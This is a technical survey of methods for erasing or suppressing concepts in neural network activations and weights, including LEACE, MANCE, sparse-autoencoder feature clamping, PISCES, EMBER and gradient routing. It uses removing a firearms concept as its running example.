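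SPLINCE also has this problem, because it is designed to keep the task readable. Erasing the concept completely, so that even a nonlinear reader can't find it, doesn't solve the problem either if the activations still carry information about the task.

He and colleagues measured the effect on an image model's activations for 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

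After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But on new images, an attacker who knew each diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. Most of the remaining signal was nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached only 0.606. Linear detection of a collapsed lung also fell, from 0.907 to 0.731.

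He et al. therefore propose erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis, which removes at most two directions. Linear detection of a collapsed lung recovered to 0.865, while the attacker did about as well as before, at 0.767. By design, the method leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis. In a second test, on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the advantage over LEACE appeared mainly for strongly correlated pairs, and the planned test over all pairs was not statistically significant.

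Subtracting the average effect of a tube from every image that had one made tubes easier to detect. It raised a neural network's AUROC at finding them by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited activations. Most of the average difference between images with and without tubes comes from the difference in diagnosis, so the subtraction shifted the tube images away from other images with the same diagnosis.

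A language model's later layers can combine a surviving hunting signal with a trace of guns, much as an attacker can use a known diagnosis. *LEACE* reports an earlier result consistent with this. Erasing gender from BERT's activations for short biographies reduced a profession classifier's accuracy gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations brought the gap back up to 0.158. The retrained classifier may have been using gender information that survived within professions.

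### Nonlinear erasure

Two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Suppose one group's values along a direction are all close to 0, and the other's are split evenly between values near −1 and values near 1. A linear readout gains nothing from that direction, but a small neural network can easily use it to separate the groups. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could use this difference too.

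*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to concepts that are encoded nonlinearly, with a method called IGBP. IGBP trains a neural classifier to detect the concept, moves each activation along the classifier's gradient towards the point where the classifier gives even odds, then repeats with a new classifier. Unlike INLP, it does not remove a dimension in each round.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) trains a separate encoder network to rewrite the activations so that they depend less and less on the concept. If the researcher has labels for a task, an extra training term rewards the encoder for keeping information relevant to that task. An encoder trained too briefly loses useful information, but too much training before the erasure starts can produce activations so complex that the concept is harder to remove. The rewritten activations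 may also have fewer dimensions than the originals, so the researcher can't always put them back into the model.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose keeping every edit close to activations that real text produces. They assume that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that edits which leave this region damage other concepts. Their method, MANCE, works on each activation in small steps:

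1. Train a small neural network to detect the concept, and find the direction in which its output changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the network's direction that lies along those main directions.
4. Subtract the activation's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

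It repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds. A stronger version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings. For 39 of these, they used 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and tested three concepts in each: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a response is safe. The other 80 came from erasing each of 40 facial attributes in an image model under two regimes. They measured damage on the five attributes most correlated with the target in the entangled regime, and on the five least correlated in the disentangled regime. For the target "male", the entangled controls included wearing lipstick, which has a correlation of about 0.8 with the target in absolute value.

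They compared the methods under a fixed limit on how much accuracy the control concepts could lose. Leakage here is how far a new neural probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. The language results, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Leakage, controls lose at most 1 point | Settings within limit | Leakage, controls lose at most 3 points | Settings within limit |
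|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 of 39 | 13.8 | 39 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 of 39 | 9.4 | 38 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 of 39 | 4.0 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 37 of 39 |

Results for individual concepts vary widely around these averages. For sycophancy, LEACE alone reduced the neural probe's accuracy to chance. For gender, 14.8 points of leakage remained even after LEACE and the removal of the two variance directions, and the later steps of MANCE++ cut this to 1.0. Keeping to the manifold seems to matter, since a version without that restriction, with steps of similar size, left 5.7 points of leakage and stayed within the one-point limit in only 20 settings.

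Entanglement made a large difference in the image tests. MANCE++ stayed within a one-point limit for 39 of the 40 attributes in the disentangled regime but only 19 in the entangled one. Obliviator stayed within that limit for 15 and 2, respectively. With a three-point limit, the counts for MANCE++ rose to 40 and 34.

Correlation makes some of this damage unavoidable. If an edit made the activations fully independent of the target, every readout, linear or not, would have zero covariance with the target's label, so the ceiling of 1 − ρ² would apply to all of them. At a correlation of 0.8, no readout could explain more than 36% of the variance in lipstick. If a method appeared to erase "male" completely and leave lipstick intact, the probe was probably too weak to detect what remained of "male".

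There are other reasons to treat the zeros with caution. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues used the same test data to pick the round with the least leakage and to score it, which makes the result look better than it should. Their tables also give inconsistent results for Obliviator. In one table it stays within the one-point limit in all 39 language settings, with 4.3 points of leakage, while in another it stays within the limit in only 13, with no leakage. Finally, they measured everything with probes on stored activations, so the tests don't show how a model behaves when it runs on the edited ones.

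### Removing a whole subspace

The methods so far remove whatever predicts the label. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead describe all the main directions in which activations vary across a concept's texts. They use a soft projection matrix called a conceptor, which multiplies the activations along each of these directions by σ/(σ + α⁻²). Here σ is the average squared size of the activations along that direction, and the researcher chooses α. To suppress the concept, they apply the identity matrix minus the conceptor, an operation they call NOT.

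Each conceptor uses sentences from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment. In two Gemma models, the top ten directions of the pooled sentences captured at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the positive and negative means, while directions from either set alone captured about 10%. Suppressing the pooled subspace therefore removes nearly everything that projecting out the difference of means would remove, but it also removes style, context and anything else the sentences share.

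How much a projection removes of other concepts depends on how much their subspaces overlap with the one removed. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that NOT applied to sentiment preserves at least 80% of political leaning and of depression. The 80% figure fits political leaning, whose overlap with sentiment was about 0.19. But depression's overlap with sentiment was 0.34, so fully projecting out the ten-dimensional sentiment subspace would leave only about 66% of depression.

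The extra directions may help keep the text fluent during steering, but they mostly make suppression less precise, unless the concept needs several dimensions, as the days of the week do.

### Choosing a method

With only a few hundred labelled texts, difference of means is probably the safest choice. It uses only two averages. LEACE also uses the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for activations of 4,096 numbers. The language-model experiments in *LEACE* used about 4 million tokens to fit each edit.

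With that much text, LEACE is the better default. It gives the same guarantee with a smaller change, and it took under four seconds in Avitan and colleagues' timings. INLP's main remaining advantage is that its rounds can target subgroups one at a time, but when the subgroups have labels, erasing the concept within each one is more direct.

SPLINCE suits a researcher who knows which neighbouring concept must be preserved and has labels for it. It doesn't protect unlabelled neighbours, and it may damage some of them more than LEACE does because its edit is larger. For example, a researcher removing the concept of firearms could use SPLINCE to protect hunting, then test archery and military history to see how the larger edit affected them.

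A developer worried about nonlinear traces should first run LEACE and train a neural probe on the result, because LEACE is enough for some concepts. If the probe can still detect the concept, the next method to try is MANCE++, which has the best published results among methods whose output can go back into the model. It took about eight minutes for one concept in one model. It would also slow down a model in use, because it has to search for nearest neighbours for every new activation.

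A researcher who only wants to know how much a concept affects a model's answers may not need to erase it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated texts such as CVs from an explicit causal model. They could then change one concept, regenerate the text and measure the true effect on a classifier's answer. Across five models, matching gave the best estimates of this effect overall, better than linear erasure. Matching compares the answers on existing texts that are similar apart from the concept.

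All the erasure methods need labelled examples, so they can remove only a concept that someone has already defined. Without labels, a researcher has to look for the concept among features that a network has learned on its own.

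## Suppressing the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies features without needing labels. Clamping the ones that stand for firearms is simple, but finding them is much harder.

### Clamping features

The procedure has five steps:

1. Encode the activation h, which gives a strength zⱼ for every feature j.
2. Select the features to suppress.
3. Set their strengths to zero or to a negative number.
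4. Decode the edited strengths into a new activation.
5. Add back the reconstruction error, which is the difference between h and what the SAE decodes from the unedited strengths.

The last step matters because no SAE reproduces activations perfectly. Without it, the model's behaviour could change even if the researcher edited nothing.

Decoding is linear, so the whole procedure reduces to one line:

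h' = h − Σ (zⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ is its new strength, and the sum runs over the selected features. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes this shortcut for steering by applying a feature's direction directly to the original activation, which keeps reconstruction error out of the edit.

The error contains everything the dictionary failed to capture. If that includes some of the model's gun content, restoring the error puts that content back.

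Clamping can be more precise than projection. In the earlier example, firearms is u = (1, 0) and hunting is v = (0.6, 0.8). A text about bow hunting has the activation v, and projecting out u reduces it to (0, 0.8). An SAE could instead detect firearms with the encoder vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with u and 0 with v. The bow-hunting text then has a firearms strength of zero, so clamping that strength to zero changes nothing. For a text about both, with activation u + v, clamping subtracts u and leaves all of v. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the encoder vector is a probe vector and dⱼ is a representation vector, and an SAE learns the two separately.

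This precision depends on the encoder. If the encoder assigns the firearms feature a strength of zero on a text about guns, clamping that strength to zero changes nothing, whereas a projection would still remove the component along u.

Clamping features to negative values is common because the selected features usually miss part of the concept, and subtracting more than they contribute can offset the part they miss. However, clamping a feature to −5 on every token also changes texts unrelated to guns, as negative steering does. Applying the negative value only where the feature is already active avoids most of these changes.

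### Selecting features by input or by output

A feature can be related to guns by being active on texts about guns or by making the model more likely to write about them. Many features do only one of these.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. It multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then takes the highest-scoring tokens. The input score is high if those tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when someone turns the feature up. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered far better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept.

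*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence in turn. It first ranks each feature by

C(f) = (share of concept prompts on which f is active) − (share of neutral prompts on which f is active)

and keeps the top 300. A feature active on 80% of gun prompts and 5% of neutral ones would score 0.75. It then clamps each of these features to a reference value, adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and discards any feature for which the total is below 0.01. A total of 0.01 means that half a percentage point of probability has moved from some tokens to others. This removes features that do nothing, but a feature that affected only punctuation could still pass.

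Both studies are about steering, and suppression may need different features. Suppose later layers use a feature to recall facts about rifles. Turning it up might not make the model talk about rifles, so it would get a low steering score, but setting it to zero could block the recall. Suppressing only features that promote gun words might stop the model from writing those words while leaving it able to recognise a correct answer. Researchers should therefore suppress each candidate feature in turn and rank the candidates by how far accuracy falls on the target questions compared with questions about near neighbours.

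### Why one feature is rarely one concept

Even a well-chosen feature usually covers only part of a concept. A dictionary can divide a concept among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. Rifles, pistols and gun law might each have their own feature, for example. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting only the features with the highest activation statistics does not give the best steering. Features close in direction to a trained probe tend to work about equally well, so the paper recommends also selecting these split neighbours.

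The number of features involved can be very large. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used an optimisation method to look for the smallest set of features that could change which country a model assigns to a city. From three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, the method selected 12,900, 3,654 and 2,828 features. Many of these were rarely active and may have contributed little, but the country a city is in is a much narrower concept than firearms.

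Absorption is a less visible problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the case where other features partly capture a concept that its main feature should represent. Training encourages this by rewarding the use of few features. Suppose the direction for guns is g, and "Glock", a make of pistol, adds a brand direction b. An SAE could represent a text about a Glock with two features, g and b, or with a single Glock feature that points along g + b. Training favours the single feature, so the general gun feature stays at zero on that text, and clamping it has no effect there. The gun feature would look reliable on most texts about guns, so a researcher might notice the gap only by testing specific brands.

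Concepts with two opposite ends cause a different kind of fragmentation. In most SAEs, a feature's strength can't be negative, so a contrast such as male and female needs a separate feature for each end. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. One of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Setting such a feature to zero removes both ends, which is useful for suppressing gender as a whole but removes too much if the target is only one end.

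Some concepts lie on curved surfaces. The weekdays, for example, may form a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, days and colours. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

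Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, the same few features are active for every value, and their strengths together give the position on the shape. In tiling, each feature covers one region, such as a range of temperatures. In dilution, many redundant features are active at once, some covering narrow regions and others broad ones. They trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial data that mixed known shapes, and capture was best when each activation used about four features. Unrelated shapes shared features when each activation used fewer, and dilution occurred when it used more. SAEs trained on real language models showed a mixture of capture and tiling that was mostly dilution.

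When several features tile a concept, clamping a "hot" feature leaves "warm" and "cold" in place. It can also push the activation off the surface, to a point that no real text produces, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why editing single features is often ineffective or brittle. Suppressing the whole concept requires the whole group of features. Bhalla and colleagues find such groups from statistics on which features are active together and which exclude each other, and warn that similar directions alone may not identify them. Choosing additional features to suppress by how close they are to a probe's direction could therefore miss part of a curved concept.

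The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and looked for close one-to-one matches with the features of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. By several other measures, including how well single features detect given concepts, the SAEs trained on less data did about as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. A researcher can therefore find usable features in an SAE trained on less data, but should not expect a feature number or a published list of "gun features" to carry over from one SAE to another.

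### The effect of one feature across contexts

Setting a feature to zero always moves the activation along the same direction. The effect on the output can still vary, because later layers are nonlinear and combine the edited activation with the rest of the prompt.

Hoang and colleagues measured how much the effect of suppressing a feature varies across prompts. They found many prompts on which the feature was active, ran each one with and without it, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, so they differed only in the feature. The researchers then compared the directions of these changes across prompts. If nearly all the changes pointed the same way, the feature had a consistent one-dimensional effect.

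The experiment used one layer of Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE. In one task, changing a city's country, 10,632 features were active on enough prompts to analyse. Only 25 of these, or about one in 425, had a consistent one-dimensional effect. A larger share, 14% to 36% depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions.

The other group came from tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or applying a made-up rule. Only three of 239 selected features had a consistent one-dimensional effect. Varying effects are expected here, because a feature that helps to copy a word must promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In one task, removing nine of the selected features together still reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

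The result is a bigger problem for steering than for suppression, because someone who turns up a feature to get a particular output needs its effect to be predictable. Removing "France" should affect a question about capital cities differently from a question about cheese, so varying effects are compatible with having removed one concept. But they make collateral damage harder to measure, because a researcher can infer little from a small set of neighbour questions about the ones that weren't asked. The study covers a single small model, and Hoang and colleagues describe their cut-offs as reporting thresholds, not universal constants, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the general rarity.

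### Cosine-scored SAEs

Some of the imprecision comes from how standard SAEs determine which features are active. The encoder scores a feature by the dot product w·x, which depends on both the length of the activation x and its angle to the encoder vector w. An activation of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to w gets the same score as one of length 1 that points along w.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues that this measures the wrong thing. Most current models rescale an activation to a standard length before each block uses it, so the original length has little influence on what the block computes. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

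They replaced the dot product with

score = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + c

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation and a, b and c are numbers learned in training. With a = 1 this is the standard score, up to a constant scale, and with a = 0 the length has no effect. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, a single shared a settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own a, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

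The two kinds of SAE reconstructed activations about equally well overall but learned different features. Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's 64,450 working features had a counterpart in the cosine-scored one. The other 55,789 had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. On eight classification tasks, the best single feature averaged 81.3% accuracy in the cosine-scored SAE and 66.7% in the standard one.

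Naihin and Stambler then used a probe to rank the features for a target concept, removed more and more of them, and compared the intended effect on the target with the unintended effects on other concepts:

| SAE | Intended-to-unintended ratio, fewest features removed | Ratio, most features removed | Unintended effect, most features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Cosine-scored | 8.4 | 21.8 | 0.017 |

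Multiplying the last two columns gives intended effects of about 0.42 and 0.37, so both SAEs removed the target to a similar degree but differed in how much damage they did. With a standard SAE, removing more features seems to bring in more that are tied to activation length, and these are entangled with every concept. Because of splitting and absorption, a researcher has to remove many features, so a ratio that falls with each addition is a serious problem. The cosine-scored SAE appears to solve it.

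That conclusion comes from one layer of one model. It is about scores, so it doesn't show whether the model could still answer questions about the target. The advantage in single-feature accuracy shrank to 3.4 points in Gemma 2 2B and disappeared at deep layers of models with an older kind of normalisation. The standard SAE was better at detecting sentiment.

Another repair is to train the SAE to separate concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which studies image generators, observes that ordinary SAE training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but not the separation of concepts. It adds a training term that makes the feature strengths of two images more alike if they share a concept label and less alike if they don't. The aim is to suppress, for example, dogs in a cartoon style while keeping dogs in an ink style. This requires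 labels before training, so it gives up the main convenience of an SAE, which is that it learns features without them.

### PISCES

Clamping has to be applied every time the model runs, and anyone who controls the software can switch it off. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, instead uses SAE features to edit the model's weights.

It works on the MLP blocks. Each neuron i in an MLP block has a fixed vector vᵢ, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how active its neuron is:

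MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

An SAE trained on the outputs of a block can therefore also break down the individual vectors, because the outputs are made of them. PISCES then proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply each feature's direction by the model's final matrix to get its highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Keep the features for which many of these tokens relate to the concept and few do not, and check the selection by hand.
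2. Encode every vector vᵢ to find how strongly it contains each selected feature. Call the largest strength of feature f across all the vectors m̂.
3. Select the vectors in which the strength of f is at least τ·m̂. The researcher chooses τ, between 0 and 1.
4. In those vectors, set the strength of f to −μ·m̂, where the researcher chooses μ.
5. Decode each edited vector and put it in place of the original.

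For example, if the largest strength is 4, setting τ = 0.5 and μ = 1 selects every vector with a strength of 2 or more and changes each of those strengths to −4. The edit changes the model's activations only when an edited neuron is active.

The threshold τ limits how much reconstruction error the edits introduce. PISCES replaces each vector with its reconstruction and does not add the error back, so every edited vector is slightly wrong in ways unrelated to the concept. These errors build up as more vectors are edited. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the model tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU, the broad academic exam, when a concept needed more features (correlation −0.64).

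Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with four other methods, including RMU and ELM, which both fine-tune the model. RMU disrupts the internal activations for texts about the concept, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights that changes which words the model predicts. The results for Gemma 2 2B, as percentages of the unedited model's scores, were:

| Method | Accuracy left on the target | Similar-domain accuracy kept | MMLU kept |
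|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |

PISCES and ELM removed the target about equally well, but ELM did far more damage to similar domains. PISCES's advantage over RMU is less certain, because their 95% confidence intervals for similar domains, about 5 points either way, overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES left 7.7% of target accuracy and kept 87.6% of similar-domain accuracy, compared with 8.3% and 86.7% for RMU. Both left MMLU almost intact. PISCES held up better when the researchers fine-tuned the edited Llama on related text, with target accuracy returning to 65.4% of its original level, compared with 93.2% for RMU.

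PISCES did best on concepts for which the SAE had clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worst on uranium, for which it had none. The better the features matched the concept, the less target accuracy tended to remain (correlation −0.72). If a dictionary's firearms features are vague, changing τ and μ is unlikely to make the edit work.

The scores above come from open questions, where the model writes the answer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) also used multiple-choice questions to test models with a concept erased, and PISCES did poorly on them. They attribute this to PISCES being designed to target what the model writes. It selects features by the words they promote, so it may well leave features that help the model recognise a correct answer. Suslik and Geva also worked on PISCES, so they are reporting a weakness in their own method.

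### Token embeddings and EMBER

PISCES edits only the MLP blocks, but the residual stream starts with the token's embedding, a vector. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" already carries part of the concept of Harry Potter, an edit to the MLP blocks leaves that part in the stream. Suslik and colleagues propose a method, EMBER, that removes it.

EMBER uses matrix factorisation in place of an SAE, which Suslik and colleagues found unsuitable for embeddings. It takes the embeddings of all tokens that appear in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and approximates each as a sum of shared directions. Each direction can contribute to only 1% of the tokens, so it tends to belong to a small related group such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER keeps the directions that contribute much more to tokens found only in the concept sentences than to tokens found only in the neutral ones,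 and a language model checks that the tokens fit the concept. It then subtracts δ times the contribution of these directions from the embedding of each affected concept token. Setting δ to 1 removes exactly the estimated contribution. Suslik and colleagues found that larger values, which reverse the contribution as negative clamping does, often worked better. Everything else in the embedding, including the approximation error, stays the same.

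They added EMBER to RMU and to CRISP. CRISP finds SAE features that are strongly active on texts about the concept but not on neutral texts, then fine-tunes the model to suppress those features on the former and preserve them on the latter. On multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts, where guessing scores 25%, the unedited Gemma 2 2B scored 73.3% and the unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4%. After erasure and a brief fine-tuning on related paragraphs, to see how quickly the knowledge returned, the scores were:

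| Method | Gemma, alone | Gemma, with EMBER | Llama, alone | Llama, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56% | 47% | 70% | 47% |
| CRISP | 55% | 42% | 76% | 52% |

A version that used matrix factorisation for both the MLP blocks and the embeddings regained the least on Llama, reaching only 35%.

Before any relearning, EMBER also made the erasure more precise on multiple-choice questions. Adding it to RMU on Gemma lowered target accuracy from 43.4% to 29.9% and raised accuracy on similar domains from 72.4% to 80.8%. The latter can rise because the researchers tune each combination for the best balance, and removing part of the concept from the embeddings allows a gentler edit elsewhere. The result was less favourable on open questions, where adding EMBER to CRISP on Gemma raised target accuracy from 2.1% to 10.1%, although similar-domain accuracy recovered from 41.9% to 69.1%. CRISP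 alone had apparently suppressed the target by making the model worse at a much wider range of questions.

To test whether the direction of the edit mattered, Suslik and colleagues edited the same embeddings with random noise, scaled to each token's EMBER edit and tuned separately. Llama scored 76.9% on the target with noise, compared with 45.8% with EMBER alone.

EMBER changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept, and the damage depended on how specific a token was to that concept. After EMBER removed Harry Potter, Gemma still described Prince Harry correctly. After it removed Valentine's Day, Llama could describe the scent of a rose, but it explained "romance" as a musical style and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Similar failures on concept-specific words occurred with methods that don't edit embeddings, so EMBER is not the only cause. The edits covered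 only English tokens, so the concept would probably survive in other languages.

### The case against SAEs

Researchers have serious doubts about whether SAEs are worth using. Hoang and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods from Wu and colleagues, as evidence that SAE features are unreliable for steering language models and often do worse than simpler baselines. Zhu and colleagues likewise report that difference of means can beat SAEs on steering benchmarks. Hoang and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and at detecting concepts with a few features. If that result holds, doing well on such tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features.

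SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, includes two that involve suppression. The unlearning test suppresses the features associated with a subject and measures whether the model loses knowledge of that subject while keeping other knowledge. The other measures whether removing the features of one class affects mainly that class. Ghosh and colleagues found that, of all the SAEBench tests, unlearning depended most on configuration. Scores varied substantially with the type of SAE, the number of active features and the amount of training data, and more data did not reliably improve them. An unlearning score for one SAE, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about other SAEs.

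Defenders of SAEs reply that the tests used badly chosen features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares feature selection with a steering baseline from Wu and colleagues that did not select features. Choosing features by how they changed the model's confidence in its next token raised steering scores by large margins in all three models tested, and also beat choosing them by output score. Zhu and colleagues instead blame the dictionary, and report that their SAE, which allows both positive and negative feature strengths, matches or surpasses difference of means. The cosine-scored results also suggest that much of the collateral damage comes from a correctable flaw in standard encoders.

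These replies restore much of the case for steering with SAEs, but they support suppression less well, because turning a feature up successfully doesn't show that turning it down removes the concept. Selecting better features also usually requires texts with and without the concept, or repeated runs of the model. A researcher with such texts could use them to fit LEACE, which offers a guarantee about linear readouts that clamping lacks. SAEs have a clearer advantage when labels are scarce. For instance, the first step of PISCES needs only a rough list of words related to the concept.

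Suslik and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison for suppression, between CRISP, which uses SAE features, and RMU, which does not. On Gemma, CRISP suppressed the target more, leaving accuracy at 32.9% against 43.4% for RMU, while accuracy on similar domains was 70.9% for CRISP and 72.4% for RMU. On Llama, RMU suppressed the target more, leaving accuracy at 22.8% against 36.9% for CRISP, and kept slightly higher accuracy on similar domains, at 78.0% against 76.6%. SAE features thus gave no consistent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Neither this comparison nor the one for PISCES included a linear erasure method such as LEACE, so it remains unclear whether clamping or editing features is more precise than removing a labelled direction.

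For firearms, it would be sensible to look through the dictionary first. If it contains several clear gun features that stay inactive on archery and on barrels of oil, clamping them is worth testing against difference of means or LEACE on the same questions. If the features are vague or also activate on other weapons, a better SAE may help, but only to the extent that the model represents guns separately from other concepts, which depends on how the model was trained.

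## Training a model so that the concept is kept apart

Someone who controls the training can choose in advance where the model will represent the concept, and later remove it from there without having to search for it.

### Sparse concept anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, reserved a direction for a concept and pulled a few labelled examples onto it during training. They tested this by trying to remove the concept of red from a tiny autoencoder that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values to four or five numbers and then rebuilds the colour.

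The network rescales every activation z to length one, and v is the reserved direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus three penalties:

1. Separation applies to pairs of activations that point in almost the same direction, and spreads the colours out.
2. The anchor, 1 − z·v, applies only to examples labelled red. It is zero when the activation lies exactly along v.
3. Repulsion applies to every example and grows with the activation's component along v.

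Repulsion dominates early in training and clears the reserved dimension, and the anchor dominates later. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a red label. Fraser and Wielopolski deleted red after training by zeroing every weight that writes to or reads from the reserved dimension.

Without the repulsion penalty, this deletion damaged cyan, the opposite of red, as badly as red, because nothing had stopped the network from using the dimension for cyan too. With the penalty, the deletion raised the mean squared error on red from 0 to 0.34, about what a random colour would give, and did no measurable damage to cyan, lime, purple, black, grey or white.

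Across all colours, the error followed the cube of the colour's similarity to red, which accounted for 98% of the variation in error (R² = 0.98). But Fraser and Wielopolski chose that network from 60 training runs for its selectivity. The average R² over the runs was 0.86, with a spread of 0.15. The average is the fairer guide because training a large language model 60 times to keep the best copy would be impractical.

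A high R² means that a colour's similarity to red predicts the damage well, and it can be high even if the damage to similar colours is large. With a cubic relationship, a colour with a similarity of 0.5 has an eighth of red's error, and one with a similarity of 0.8 has about half. Colours close to red, such as orange, therefore also get worse.

Fraser and Wielopolski count this graded damage as a success. By the definition of entailed loss used here, most of it is collateral, because a network could rebuild orange correctly without being able to rebuild red. Some of it is unavoidable because the network's output changes gradually with its input, so a network that fails on pure red must also fail on nearly identical shades. How far the damage spreads beyond those shades depends on the network. A developer removing firearms would face the same problem with air rifles and starting pistols.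 R² can't show whether such damage is acceptable, since a network that damages orange by the predicted amount gets a perfect score.

The colour network is also a much easier case than a language model. All the information its decoder gets about a colour passes through five numbers, so emptying one of them leaves the concept few other routes to the output. A transformer has many more, because later layers can write the concept back in. Fraser and Wielopolski list such bypasses as an open problem, and expect that linguistic concepts may need a larger share of labelled examples. They have not tried the method on a language model. Their experiment is good evidence that removing a concept from the weights requires a dimension nothing else uses, but it gives little reason to expect that 83 labels would be enough to isolate the concept of guns.

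### Gradient routing and selective masking

Gradient routing, which researchers have tested on language models, controls which weights learn from which texts. For each training text, ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would help the model predict that text. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the text's label, so that only a chosen part of the network learns from labelled text. Deleting that part after training should remove what it learned.

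Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, first tried this with a single word. They trained a model with 303 million parameters, and whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, they checked which words lay closest to that coordinate. "California" was the closest, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

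Cloud and colleagues call this spread absorption (unrelated to the absorption of SAE features). Once a part of the network has learned something useful from labelled text, it also helps to predict related unlabelled text, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it can reduce precision by drawing in neighbouring concepts. If the concept is California, suppressing it should remove Sacramento but leave Oregon intact.

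In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons was far from precise, since it raised the prediction error by 1.94 on general text and by only 1.69 on biology text related to weapons. A short round of training on general text removed most of the added error on general text. After further training on two of the biology documents, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text. The remaining increase on biology text was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed words from the measurement, so the model had lost more than those words.

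Selective gradient masking is a later version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons for the target and treats each text according to its label:

- Text labelled as the target runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
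- Text without a confident label trains the whole model as usual.

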